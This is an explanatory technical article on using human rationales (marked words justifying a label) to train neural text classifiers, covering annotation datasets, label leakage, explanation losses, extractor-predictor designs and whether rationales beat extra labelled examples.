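# Human rationales as training signals for neural models

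## What is a human rationale, and why train a model on it?

A human rationale is a person's stated reason for giving a text a certain label, usually the words in the text that justify it. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives the example of a one-sentence film review in which the reviewer calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to "waste any more words on it". The label, the category a model must learn to predict, is *negative*. One reader might justify that label by marking only "extraordinarily horrendous", while a more thorough reader would also mark "waste any more words on it". Both markings are rationales for the same label. A reader could instead write an explanation, such as "nobody refuses to discuss a film they liked". A written explanation can include knowledge that the review does not contain, whereas marked words can only show where the evidence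 is in the text.

In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) proposed training models on such markings and called them rationales. Ordinary supervised training gives a model texts and their labels, and rationale supervision adds the marked words. After training, the model receives only the text, because nobody marks up the new reviews it is used on.

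### How a text classifier arrives at a label

A neural text classifier assigns a text a probability for each possible label, such as 0.93 for negative and 0.07 for positive. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through layers of arithmetic, the last of which outputs the probabilities. The arithmetic depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training compares the probabilities with the correct labels, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it.

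Researchers usually fine-tune an existing model rather than train one from scratch. They take a model that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text and train it further on labelled examples of their own task. Work on rationales usually starts with BERT, a language model from 2018, or a related model. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned four models with 110 to 160 million parameters each, a size that is typical of the field but very small compared with today's leading systems.

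These models pass information between tokens through attention. For each token, the model computes non-negative weights over the tokens in the text, and these weights add up to one. The token's new representation is a weighted average of information from those tokens. A text of *n* tokens therefore yields an *n*-by-*n* grid of weights, and a model has many such grids because every layer contains several attention "heads" working in parallel. To get one score per word from a grid, researchers often use the row for a special token at the start of the text. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) also tries the average over all rows.

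An attribution method scores how much each input word contributed to a prediction. One candidate is to use the model's attention weights as the scores. Gradient methods instead calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in a word's representation. LIME alters the text many times, records the model's prediction each time, and fits a simple model to the results. These methods often disagree about the same prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019) cites several studies in which attention weights were an unreliable guide to what had driven the output.

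When judging a training method, it matters whether the test data are in-domain, meaning from the same source as the training data, or out-of-domain, meaning from a different one. Kamp and colleagues use a collection of sentences on topics such as the minimum wage, where the task is to tell arguments from other statements. One version has the same topics in the training and test sentences, while the other tests on new topics, so that merely memorising the vocabulary of the minimum wage debate does not help a model.

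### Three hopes

Researchers have wanted three things from rationales: good models from fewer examples, less reliance on misleading cues, and predictions whose reasons people would recognise.

Rationales may let a model learn from fewer examples because they help with what Zaidan and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. A film review may run to 800 words and carry a single label. Any of those words, or any combination of them, could be responsible for the label, so the learning algorithm needs many reviews to separate the words that matter from the ones that just happened to be there. An annotator who marks "the romance was enchanting" shows the algorithm which words support the label in that review. Marking rationales roughly doubled the time that most annotators spent on a review, so the benefit should be compared with that of the extra labels they could have supplied in the same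 time.

Models can also learn spurious correlations, cues that predict the label in the training data but have no real bearing on it, and more data of the same kind does not remove them. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites a classifier that told documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy, largely by using words in the message headers such as "Posting" and "Host". The paper's own dataset has the same weakness. Its task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. A network trained on the hypothesis alone still labelled 66 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, even though the task is to relate the hypothesis to the premise. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses, and certain words had become associated with certain labels ("nobody" and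 "sleeping" with contradiction, for example). Training on labels alone does nothing to discourage such shortcuts, whereas a rationale that leaves the cue unmarked can. A model that stops using the cue should also do better on out-of-domain data, where the cue no longer predicts the label.

In hate-speech detection, the same problem harms people directly. Classifiers tend to flag harmless posts because they mention a group that is often attacked. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected rationales for *HateXplain* partly to counter this and partly so that models might give reasons people recognise. They argue that training a model towards the words people pick out could make its decisions more like human ones. This is usually tested by measuring plausibility, which is how closely the model's word scores match the words people marked. In *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*,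 Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) treat efficiency, out-of-domain performance, bias and the quality of model explanations as separate objectives, which seems right because a model might well score words as people do without becoming more accurate.

### How people mark rationales

Zaidan and colleagues used 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half of them positive and half negative. One of the three researchers bolded the decisive phrases in 1,800 of the reviews using a text editor, marking an average of 8.55 phrases per review. Under the written guidelines, annotators had to mark enough phrases to make a convincing case, but they did not need to "go out of [their] way to mark everything" and could skim the plot summary.

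Annotators mark phrases in the text, even though the simple classifiers of the time worked from lists of features, such as the presence of a particular word. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, argue against asking people to pick out the useful features directly. In "Apple shares up 3%", the word "Apple" might trigger one feature for its exact spelling, another for its part of speech and a third for its sense as a company name, and an annotator has no sensible way to say which of them matters. Marking the text requires no knowledge of the model. It also leaves the data usable with later models, which is why reviews marked in 2007 could be used in experiments on BERT. A rationale is stored as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each marked token.

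Letting annotators leave out evidence creates a problem for training. DeYoung and colleagues hired two annotators to mark *all* the evidence in a subset of the same reviews. The original markings cover about 9% of the words in the training reviews, while the exhaustive ones cover 19% in the 50 reviews for which there are figures. An unmarked word in the original data may therefore still be good evidence, and a training method that treats every unmarked word as irrelevant will sometimes teach the model to ignore something useful.

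Other datasets came about differently. For e-SNLI, 6,325 crowd workers received labelled sentence pairs, marked the words they considered essential, and then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. In one pair, the premise describes a blond child and the hypothesis gives the child brown hair. The annotator marked "blond" and "brown" and wrote, in effect, that a blond child would not have brown hair. HateXplain contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three workers labelled each post, and where the majority found it hateful or offensive, two or three workers marked the parts that could justify that label. Their markings differ, so anyone using the data must merge them. Mathew and colleagues average the markings, while Kamp and colleagues try keeping every word that anyone marked and, separately, only the words that everyone marked.

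The rationales in two widely used datasets were not originally collected to justify labels. One of them, MultiRC, is a reading comprehension test in which a model judges whether a proposed answer to a question is true. In one passage, a girl named Susan calls all of her friends about a birthday party, and we learn separately that she has five friends. A reader must combine the two statements to confirm that she called five people. To check that each question required more than one sentence, the dataset's creators recorded which sentences it required, and later researchers adopted those sentences as rationales.

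Rationales derived from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) are even further from reasons given by a person. The dataset consists of short snippets from film reviews, each divided into a tree of nested phrases, with a crowd-sourced sentiment rating for every phrase. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) converts these ratings into rationales with an algorithm that starts from the whole snippet and works down the tree, keeping a phrase if its rating, positive or negative, is stronger than that of every smaller phrase inside it. From a snippet praising some performances, it extracts "top notch". The result looks like something a person marked, but a heuristic selected the words using human sentiment ratings.

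The table gives the main figures. Those for HateXplain come from Mathew and colleagues and the rest from Carton, Rathore and Tan.

| Dataset | What the model must decide | Average length (words) | Share marked | Does the marking aim to cover all the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Positive or negative | 774 | 11% | No |
| SST | Positive or negative | 19 | 35% | Yes, through the rule |
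| MultiRC | Is this answer true? | 322 | 23% | Yes, every sentence the question needs |
| FEVER | Does a Wikipedia text support or refute a claim? | 321 | 24% | Disputed |
| e-SNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | 21 | 25% | Disputed |
| WikiAttack | Does a comment contain a personal attack? | 52 | 19% | Yes |
| HateXplain | Hateful, offensive or normal | 23 | About 23% of a hateful or offensive post | Only parts that could justify the label |

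The shares are approximate. Kamp and colleagues, for instance, get 46% for SST. The last column is also less certain than it looks. DeYoung and colleagues class the FEVER rationales as more or less exhaustive, while Carton, Rathore and Tan expect them to miss evidence because each is one continuous passage. Both teams take e-SNLI to be exhaustive. Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree, and the original instructions support their view, because Camburu and colleagues accepted explanations that named a single relevant element for contradictory and neutral pairs.

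Much of the later research uses these datasets through ERASER, a collection that DeYoung and colleagues assembled so that different methods could be compared on the same tests. It puts seven datasets into one format: the film reviews, MultiRC, FEVER, e-SNLI, CoS-E (commonsense questions), BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages), and Evidence Inference (questions about the findings of clinical trials, based on full-length reports). Average text length ranges from 16 tokens in one dataset to nearly 4,800 in another. A rationale can be anything from a quarter of a sentence to a few lines in a long article, and in the clinical reports it takes up little more than 1% of the text. The datasets researchers use have changed slowly. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for testing attribution methods, still includes the film reviews, HateXplain and e-SNLI as its defaults.

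### When the marking gives the label away

Some rationales reveal the label by their form or wording, regardless of the evidence they contain, which is called label leakage. e-SNLI is the standard example because its annotators followed a different rule for each label. They had to mark at least one word in the premise for entailment and at least one word in each sentence for contradiction, and they could mark words only in the hypothesis for neutral pairs. A model that receives the marked words can therefore rule out "neutral" whenever the premise has a mark, without understanding either sentence. The proportion of marked words is also a clue, since it is close to 40% in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral ones.

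Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, trained BERT on both full texts and rationale-only versions, then tested it on the rationales alone. Its accuracy on e-SNLI was close to 100%, which they attributed mainly to leakage. The written explanations in e-SNLI also leak the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time, compared with about 84% for a similar network that read the two sentences instead. Annotators had fallen into set phrases, such as "just because … doesn't mean …", which strongly indicates a neutral pair.

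The rationales in WikiAttack, a set of comments by Wikipedia editors, reveal the label more crudely. Annotators marked the personal attacks in each comment, so they had nothing to mark in comments without one. On average, they marked 35% of an attacking comment and less than 5% of a harmless one, so an empty rationale almost gives away the label. Better instructions would not fix this because, as Wiegreffe and Marasović observe, the absence of offensive content is what justifies "no attack", and annotators cannot highlight something that isn't there. HateXplain has the same problem, since its normal posts have no markings.

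Leakage is a problem when the rationale is part of the model's input. High accuracy on rationales alone may then show only that the model has learned the annotators' rules, which is no use on a new text that nobody has marked. A method that uses the markings only to guide attention during training avoids this problem, but it still needs a way to handle texts without marks. Mathew and colleagues set the target for normal posts to equal attention on every word. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) drops the attention target for those posts and trains on their labels alone.

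## How is a rationale built into training?

Ordinary training takes texts, X, and their labels, Y, and searches for the model parameters, θ, that fit them best. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) describes this as looking for the θ that maximises p(Y | X, θ) × p(θ). The first factor is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the correct labels. The second factor, the prior, favours some parameters over others, such as small values over large ones, regardless of how well they fit the labels.

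A person's rationale can be used in training as a target, an input or a prior. As a target, it is something the model must predict along with the label. As an input, it is something the model reads with the text before predicting the label. As a prior, it leaves the texts and labels unchanged, but training favours parameters that fit it. Using rationales as inputs is difficult in practice because new texts don't come with them, so a person or another model has to keep supplying them.

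Marked words contain no information about a model's parameters, so researchers who use them to set a prior need a rule for translating them into parameters, which Hase and Bansal call an interpretation. An annotator who marks "hate" in a film review is pointing out the word that reveals the reviewer's opinion. The researcher then infers that the model should put a high attention weight on that word in its final layer, and this inference could be wrong even if the annotator is right.

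These roles overlap. Someone who wants a simple regression to produce a particular slope can add one data point with a suitably chosen value, which makes the information a target. They can also get that slope by changing the preference among slopes, which makes the same information a prior.

### Scoring the words

Hartmann and Sonntag found that the commonest way to train on marked words is to add an explanation loss:

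L = L_label + λ · L_explanation

L_label is the usual penalty for wrong labels. L_explanation measures how far the model's word scores are from the human rationale, and λ sets the weight of that difference. Hase and Bansal class this method as a prior. The model needs no rationale after training, and training can omit the second term for texts that have no human rationale.

The first step is to score each word. The scores must take little compute, because training recalculates them each time it uses a marked text. They must also be differentiable, so that the training algorithm can find which small changes to the parameters would bring the scores closer to the rationale. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) trains models with three kinds of score that meet both conditions.

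The simplest option, top-layer attention, averages the final layer's attention grids over all heads and keeps the row for the start token, because BERT uses that token to represent the whole text when it classifies. Researchers disagree about which parts of the model to train this way. According to Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, some supervise every head in every layer and others only the final layer, while one team got its largest gains from supervising three heads.

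By the final layer, however, each position holds a mixture of information from the whole text. A high weight on the position of "movie" may mean that the model is using information about "hate" that an earlier layer moved there. Attention rollout tries to trace this information back to the original words. It first replaces each layer's grid A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The added half represents the part of a token's representation that bypasses attention unchanged. Rollout then multiplies the grids together across the layers. Suppose in a two-layer model the start token gives "movie" a weight of 0.8 in the upper layer, and "movie" gives "hate" a weight of 0.6 in the lower one. After halving, this route alone adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the score for "hate". Ferreira and colleagues call top-layer attention a local technique and rollout a global one,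 since rollout takes every layer into account.

Input-times-gradient, also a global method, multiplies each of the numbers that represent a word by its gradient (the output's sensitivity to that number) and adds up the products to get the word's score. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, chose it over more elaborate gradient methods because it needs only one backward pass per text. They also tried a learned extractor, a model trained to produce the scores itself.

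### Turning the marking into a target

Attention weights add up to one, but the ones and zeros of a rationale usually do not, so the rationale needs converting before the two can be compared. Ferreira and colleagues divide each entry by the number of marked tokens. If only "hate" is marked in the review "I hate this movie", the rationale is (0, 1, 0, 0). Dividing by one leaves it unchanged, and the target puts all the attention on "hate".

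Herrewijnen and colleagues apply the softmax function instead. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each entry, giving (1, 2.718, 1, 1), and divides each result by their total, 5.718. The resulting target, (0.175, 0.475, 0.175, 0.175), puts more than half of the attention on unmarked words.

The two conversions differ more as texts get longer. Softmax always gives a marked token 2.718 times the target of an unmarked one, however many unmarked tokens there are. The film reviews in Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments average 489 tokens, 33 of them marked. In such a review, the marked tokens together get about 16% of the target attention under softmax and 100% under division. Even attention would give them 7%. Softmax therefore penalizes a model much less for using evidence the annotator left out, but it is also a weak signal on long texts.

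Input-times-gradient scores need not add up to one, and Ferreira and colleagues leave the ones and zeros unchanged for these scores. Joshi and colleagues also build targets without marking individual texts, using published lists of sentiment words and counting each listed word as important wherever it occurs.

### Measuring the disagreement

Suppose the model's attention over "I hate this movie" is (0.40, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30), so "hate" receives the least. Subtracting the softmax target from these weights gives gaps of 0.225, −0.375, 0.025 and 0.125. The table shows five ways to reduce this disagreement to a single number.

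| Loss | How to calculate it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Average the gaps, ignoring their signs | 0.188 |
| Squared error | Average the squares of the gaps | 0.052 |
| KL divergence | Add up target × ln(target ÷ attention) over all words | 0.479 |
| Order loss | Divide each marked word's attention by the highest attention on any unmarked word and subtract 1. Square the result if it is negative, otherwise count zero, and add up | 0.563 |
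| Attention mass | Add up the attention on unmarked words | 0.900 |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. Its value depends on direction, which here is from the target to the attention. Some versions divide by the number of words, which would make it 0.120. Herrewijnen and colleagues' formula for attention mass also divides this way, but the values they report fit the undivided sum.

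KL divergence is especially sensitive to marked words that receive almost no attention. If the attention on "hate" fell from 0.10 to 0.01 and the attention on "I" rose by the same amount, KL divergence would more than triple, to 1.54. Squared error would rise by 60% and absolute error by about a quarter.

Neither order loss nor attention mass uses the softmax target. Order loss reaches zero as soon as every marked word outranks every unmarked one. Attention of (0.30, 0.31, 0.19, 0.20) therefore has zero order loss, even though 69% of the weight is on unmarked words. Attention mass reaches zero only when the marked word, "hate", receives all the weight. Joshi and colleagues recommend order loss for noisy rationales, but they also suspect that its signal is too weak, since a tiny lead is enough to bring the loss to zero.

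They also test Huber loss and cross-entropy, which here are nearly equivalent to squared error and KL divergence. Huber loss combines squared and absolute error, but with their settings and scores between 0 and 1, it equals half the squared error. Their cross-entropy formula differs from KL divergence only by a quantity that depends on the rationale and not on the model, so both would adjust the parameters in the same direction.

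### How much weight to give it

The values in the table differ by a factor of 17 for a single sentence, and the gap widens with text length. The SST snippets that Herrewijnen and colleagues use average 22 tokens, 10 of them marked. If a model spreads its attention evenly over every token, the squared error against the softmax target is 0.00048 for such a snippet and 0.0000006 for the average film review, nearly 800 times less. Individual weights shrink as texts get longer, so their differences from the target shrink too, and squaring makes those differences smaller still. From the snippet to the review, absolute error falls by a factor of 55 and KL divergence by about half, while the attention-mass loss rises from 0.55 to 0.93.

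A model that is undecided between two labels has a label loss of about 0.69. If λ, the weight on the rationale loss, is 1, the squared error on an average film review would be roughly a millionth of that, so the rationales would have practically no effect on training. With the same λ, a loss based on attention mass would outweigh the label loss.

To put the two losses on the same scale, Herrewijnen and colleagues run an untrained model, divide its label loss by its explanation loss, and multiply the explanation loss by the result. For squared error in BERT, this multiplier ranged from about 30,000 on one dataset to 54 million on another. They still had to tune λ. The best value they found for squared error on film reviews was 61 with 100 training examples and 0.1 with the full 1,472. Part of that difference may be due to chance, because each search consisted of 20 trials on a development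 set of 182 reviews and varied the learning rate at the same time.

Differences in scale also complicate comparisons between losses. Joshi and colleagues found that absolute error was the most effective on unfamiliar sentiment data and attributed this to a good balance between strictness and freedom. However, Herrewijnen and colleagues report that Joshi's team used λ = 1 for every loss. Because the losses have different scales, they differed in strength as well as form, and strength could explain some of the difference in results.

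### Penalising the use of irrelevant inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, approach the problem from the other side and penalise a model for relying on inputs that should not matter. For each example *n* and input feature *d*, a person sets A to 1 if the feature is irrelevant and to 0 otherwise. The penalty is

λ · Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²

where x_nd is the value of the feature and ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to label *k*. The derivative shows how strongly the model's log-probabilities would respond to a small change in the feature. Where A is 1, a strong response raises the loss. Where A is 0, the term vanishes and the model can use the feature as it likes.

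Ross and colleagues decided against the alternative of rewarding large gradients on relevant features, because nobody knows how large those gradients should be. When a model is already confident, a small change to an important word may hardly affect the output, so the word's gradient should be small. By contrast, the gradient on an irrelevant feature should always be zero. The same objection applies to the later studies, which train input-times-gradient scores towards a target of one on every marked word.

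Ross and colleagues demonstrate the method on images of handwritten digits with an added shortcut. Each training image has a small grey square in one corner whose shade depends on the digit, but in the test images the shade is random. A small network trained on labels alone scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as the same network on ordinary digits.

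They also made tiny coloured images that could be classified correctly by either of two rules, one based on the four corner pixels and the other on the middle of the top row. Networks consistently learned the corner rule until the researchers penalised gradients in the corners, after which they could switch to the other rule. Annotating about 5% of the images was enough, or 0.2% if every training batch included annotated images. Penalising gradients at every pixel outside the corners let networks reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 when they trained on labels alone.

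In these tests the researchers knew exactly which pixels were irrelevant, but no one knows exactly which unmarked words in a film review are irrelevant. Ross and colleagues expect annotations to contain errors, which is one reason they penalise the use of a feature instead of deleting it.

Gradients also make the method fast enough to be practical. LIME took 2.59 seconds to explain one newsgroup post on a laptop, while calculating the gradients took about half a millisecond.

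They advise raising λ until the two losses are about equal, which meant setting it to 1,000 in most of their experiments. A value ten times too high or too low made little difference, but one that was far too high outweighed the labels and left the model guessing. They warn against choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data, because if both contain the same shortcut, a model that exploits it will score higher than one that does not. Herrewijnen and colleagues tuned λ by in-domain performance, so the warning applies to their choice.

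### Extracting words first, then predicting

With an explanation loss, the model still reads the whole text. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) instead splits the task between two networks. The extractor, which the paper calls the generator, selects words from the text. The predictor, which the paper calls the encoder, receives only those words and predicts the label. In the paper's example, a beer review gives five stars for appearance, and the extractor should select "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" but not the words about flavour.

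The original method uses no human rationales in training. For each word *t* the extractor outputs a probability of keeping it, and drawing from these probabilities gives a mask z, with z_t = 1 for each word kept. The cost of a mask is the prediction error plus two penalties:

λ₁ · Σ z_t + λ₂ · Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The λ₁ term is a sparsity penalty on each word kept. The λ₂ term penalises each switch between keeping and dropping words, so it favours unbroken phrases. Keeping three neighbouring words in the middle of a sentence adds a penalty of 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while keeping three scattered words adds 3λ₁ + 6λ₂. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) applies the sparsity penalty only when the selection exceeds a chosen share of the text.

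Training the extractor is difficult because it must either keep or drop each word, and gradients can't pass through a yes-or-no choice. A beer review of average length, 145 words, has more than 10⁴³ possible masks, or choices of which words to keep, which is too many to try. Lei and colleagues instead sample a few masks, calculate the loss for each, and adjust the extractor so that masks with lower loss become more likely. This works well with plenty of data. On about 1,000 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence by topic, 96% of the words the extractor selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that used attention to choose its words.

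Later versions mostly use the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the yes-or-no choice with one that has a gradient. The extractor gives each word one score for keeping it and one for dropping it, adds random noise to both, and applies softmax. If the scores are 1.0 and 0 and the noise is 0.3 and −0.2, the totals are 1.3 and −0.2, and the word gets a mask value of 0.82. Because of the noise, the extractor still tries different selections during training, as it did with sampling, but the mask value now varies smoothly with the scores. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) uses the technique to make training faster and more stable.

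Implementations also differ in how they apply the mask. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes the usual form, which rounds each mask value to 0 or 1 and multiplies the text by the results. Carton and colleagues keep the fractions. If a word has a mask value of 0.82, the predictor receives a mix of 82% of the word's own representation and 18% of the representation of BERT's mask token, a placeholder that BERT learned in its original training to treat as a missing word.

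Human rationales turn this into rationale supervision. Carton and colleagues, who use one BERT model as the extractor and another as the predictor, remove the sparsity term and put a rationale term in its place:

L = L_label + (λ / n) · Σ cross-entropy(human mark, mask value)

The sum runs over the *n* tokens in the text. A mask value of 0.82 adds −ln 0.82 = 0.20 to the sum if the annotator marked the word and −ln 0.18 = 1.71 if not. A separate length penalty is no longer necessary, since the marking already shows how much to keep. DeYoung and colleagues keep the original penalties and add a rationale term. Both versions weight every word equally, an assumption Carton and colleagues then relax with modified losses.

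In Hase and Bansal's scheme, the extractor learns to predict the human rationale, and the predictor then takes the extractor's selection as an input. People don't have to mark rationales in new texts, because the extractor selects them.

The extractor and the predictor can easily fail together. If the penalty for length is too low, the extractor may keep every word, since the full text always gives the predictor enough evidence. If the predictor has not yet learned to use the words it receives, keeping them brings no benefit, and the extractor may drop them all. Carton and colleagues reduced this risk by first training the predictor on full texts. DeYoung and colleagues ran into such failures on MultiRC and CoS-E when they trained without human rationales. The overlap between the words the extractor kept and those people had marked, on a scale from 0 to 1, was zero on both datasets. Rationale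 supervision raised it to 0.46 on MultiRC and 0.33 on CoS-E, but it stayed at zero on the two datasets with the longest texts.

DeYoung and colleagues use a pipeline, in which they train an extractor on human rationales and, separately, a predictor that takes human rationales as input. This is more stable than joint training, but the predictor is trained on text that people selected and then applied to text that the extractor selected, including its mistakes.

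One clear advantage of extraction over an explanation loss is that the predictor cannot use words it never receives. Joint training weakens this guarantee because the extractor reads the whole text and can pass its own prediction to the predictor through its choice of words. For example, it might keep a comma in every positive review and a full stop in every negative one. The predictor would then classify the reviews correctly, even though the selected punctuation shows a reader nothing about their sentiment. This is a form of label leakage.

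### Predicting the label and the rationale together

In multitask training, an encoder converts the full text into representations of its words, which two small output layers share. One layer predicts the label, and the other predicts whether a person marked each word as part of the rationale. The rationale is used only as a training target, and the layer that predicts it can be removed after training.

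The multitask model can use the same loss as the supervised extractor-predictor model, with a label term and an average cross-entropy over the words. But its predicted marks don't directly affect the label, whereas in the extractor-predictor model they determine what reaches the label predictor. Training the encoder to recognise evidence is meant to make it represent the text in a way that also helps with classification, but the model could learn to do both tasks well and still base its labels on a shortcut. When the rationale is a written explanation, the second output is text instead of marks.

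Direct comparisons between methods are rare. Hartmann and Sonntag cite a 2022 study by Pruthi and colleagues in which multitask training needed more examples than training with an explanation loss and performed slightly worse.

### Rationales as extra training examples

Marked words can also be used as separate training texts. For example, a researcher can take "I hate this movie", labelled negative, and add a second example containing only "hate", with the same label. This enlarges the training set without changing the model or the label loss. The rationale is an input during training, but the model does not need one afterwards because it has also learned from full texts.

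Carton and colleagues train BERT on a mixture of full texts and rationales alone, mainly to find out how much evidence the rationales contain. A model trained only on full texts may fail on rationales because such fragments are unfamiliar, and training on both removes that disadvantage. They create the fragments by either deleting the unmarked words or replacing each with the mask token. Deletion reduced accuracy less than masking for a model trained only on full texts, but the two methods gave almost identical results after training on both kinds of text. Training on the mixture risks label leakage, as on e-SNLI.

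In their original work, Zaidan and colleagues removed the phrases marked as evidence from the reviews. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest possible gap between two classes, and required it to be more confident about each full review than about the copy without those phrases. These copies, which they called contrast examples, did not need their own labels. A negative review may still be negative without its most damning phrases, and the method assumes only that removing them weakens the case for calling it negative.

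## Do rationales improve accuracy more than extra labelled examples would?

Adding rationales to labelled texts often makes a model more accurate. But annotators could use that time to label more texts, and few studies test which helps more. On film reviews, adding rationales has improved accuracy about as much as doubling the number of labelled reviews. On cancer pathology reports, an extra labelled report helped more than a rationale did.

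### Contrast reviews

Zaidan and colleagues represented each review as a list of 17,744 numbers, one for every word or punctuation mark that occurs at least four times in their collection. The number is zero if the word is absent. All the words that are present get the same value, which scales the list to length one. The support vector machine learns a weight for each word. Its score for a review x is w · x, the sum of each number times its weight, and a score above zero means "positive". If y is 1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one, ordinary training asks for y(w · x) ≥ 1 on every review. Each contrast review v leaves out one marked phrase and adds the condition

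y(w · x − w · v) ≥ μ

where μ is the amount of confidence the classifier should lose along with the phrase.

If the phrase is "the romance was enchanting", and "the" and "was" also occur elsewhere in the review, then x and v differ only in "romance" and "enchanting". The condition then requires the weights of these two words to have a clearly positive sum, which directly addresses the credit assignment problem.

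Training can violate either kind of condition at a price. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ ξ_i + C_contrast · Σ ξ_ij

where ξ_i is the shortfall on review i and ξ_ij is the shortfall on its j-th contrast condition, as a share of μ. A low C_contrast makes training more forgiving of badly chosen phrases.

The table gives the accuracy on 200 test reviews, averaged over nine overlapping training sets.

| Training reviews | Labels only | Rationales on half | Rationales on all |
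|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

Adding rationales to 1,600 training reviews removed about a third of the errors. If marking rationales doubles the time per review, 800 reviews with rationales take as long to annotate as 1,600 without. The 800 reviews with rationales gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for the 1,600 without. That difference amounts to fewer than two test reviews, so it is safer to treat the result as a tie. Zaidan and colleagues say that they did not establish a significant advantage for adding rationales over adding documents.

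Marking rationales in only some of the reviews looks more efficient than marking them in all. Rationales on half of the 800 reviews would take as much work as 1,200 labels, and they improved accuracy almost as much as rationales on all 800. The researchers also simulated an annotator who marks fewer phrases by keeping a random share of the marked phrases in every review, and found a similar pattern. In a follow-up study, Zaidan and Eisner modelled how each annotator chooses phrases and reported significant gains for every annotator, so the benefit did not depend on one researcher's markings.

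### How long marking takes

The claim that marking rationales doubles the time comes from a small experiment with two researchers and two paid students. They worked through 50 reviews for each of three tasks: labelling reviews, marking rationales in reviews that already had labels, and doing both at once. The times below are in seconds per kilobyte of text (about 1,000 characters).

| Annotator | Label | Rationales, label known | Both at once | Both ÷ label |
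|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A1 | 15 | 24 | 24 | 1.6 |
| Student A2 | 7 | 32 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Researcher AX | 9 | 15 | 17 | 1.9 |
| Researcher AY | 25 | 38 | 61 | 2.4 |

A2 labelled the fastest and would give up the most labels by marking rationales. A2 could label about 3,600 reviews in the time needed to label 800 and mark their rationales. Going from 800 to 1,600 labels had added 1.6 points of accuracy. If further doublings did the same, 3,600 labels would give about 90%, slightly more than the 89.3% from 800 reviews with rationales. For A1, though, rationales would be the better use of time.

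Marking rationales takes the least extra time when annotators do it while labelling, because they already have to find some of the evidence to choose a label. Every annotator took less time to do both jobs together than separately, though AY saved only a little. A project that adds rationales to existing labels therefore spends more annotation time on them.

Zaidan and colleagues regard film reviews as close to the worst case for annotation overhead, since annotators marked between 5 and 11 phrases on average to justify a single yes-or-no label. They expect a smaller overhead in tasks such as finding relations between people and companies in a text, where each label takes longer to record and needs fewer phrases to support it. Hartmann and Sonntag found no comparison of the time it takes to mark words and the time it takes to write an explanation.

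### Early neural models

Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, brought rationales to neural text classifiers. A convolutional network slides small filters over neighbouring words and keeps each filter's strongest response. They applied one to each sentence to get a vector, then trained it to classify sentences as positive rationales, negative rationales or neutral. The document's vector is the sum of its sentence vectors, each weighted by the larger of the sentence's two rationale probabilities, so a sentence that is probably neutral has little influence on the document's label.

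Their most informative baseline has a nearly identical design but learns the sentence weights from document labels alone, through ordinary attention. They also compared the model with a network that adds the sentence vectors, a network that treats the document as one long sentence, and several support vector machines, some of which used rationales. They tested on the film reviews and on four sets of clinical trial reports, where the task is to judge whether a flaw in the trial could have biased its results.

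| Task | Texts | Best model without rationales | Attention learned from labels | Attention trained on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1,800 | 87.1% | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| Random assignment of patients | 8,399 | 74.8% | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Concealment of the assignment | 11,512 | 73.7% | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Blinding of patients and staff | 7,997 | 75.1% | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| Blinding of those who assess outcomes | 2,706 | 67.3% | 63.3% | 69.7% |

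Rationales improved the attention model by 2.2 to 6.3 points. The gain was 1.3 to 3.3 points over the best model that didn't use rationales, which on three of the tasks was a support vector machine using single words and word pairs. The choice of baseline matters most on the smallest set of trial reports, where the gain over the support vector machine is less than half the gain over the attention model.

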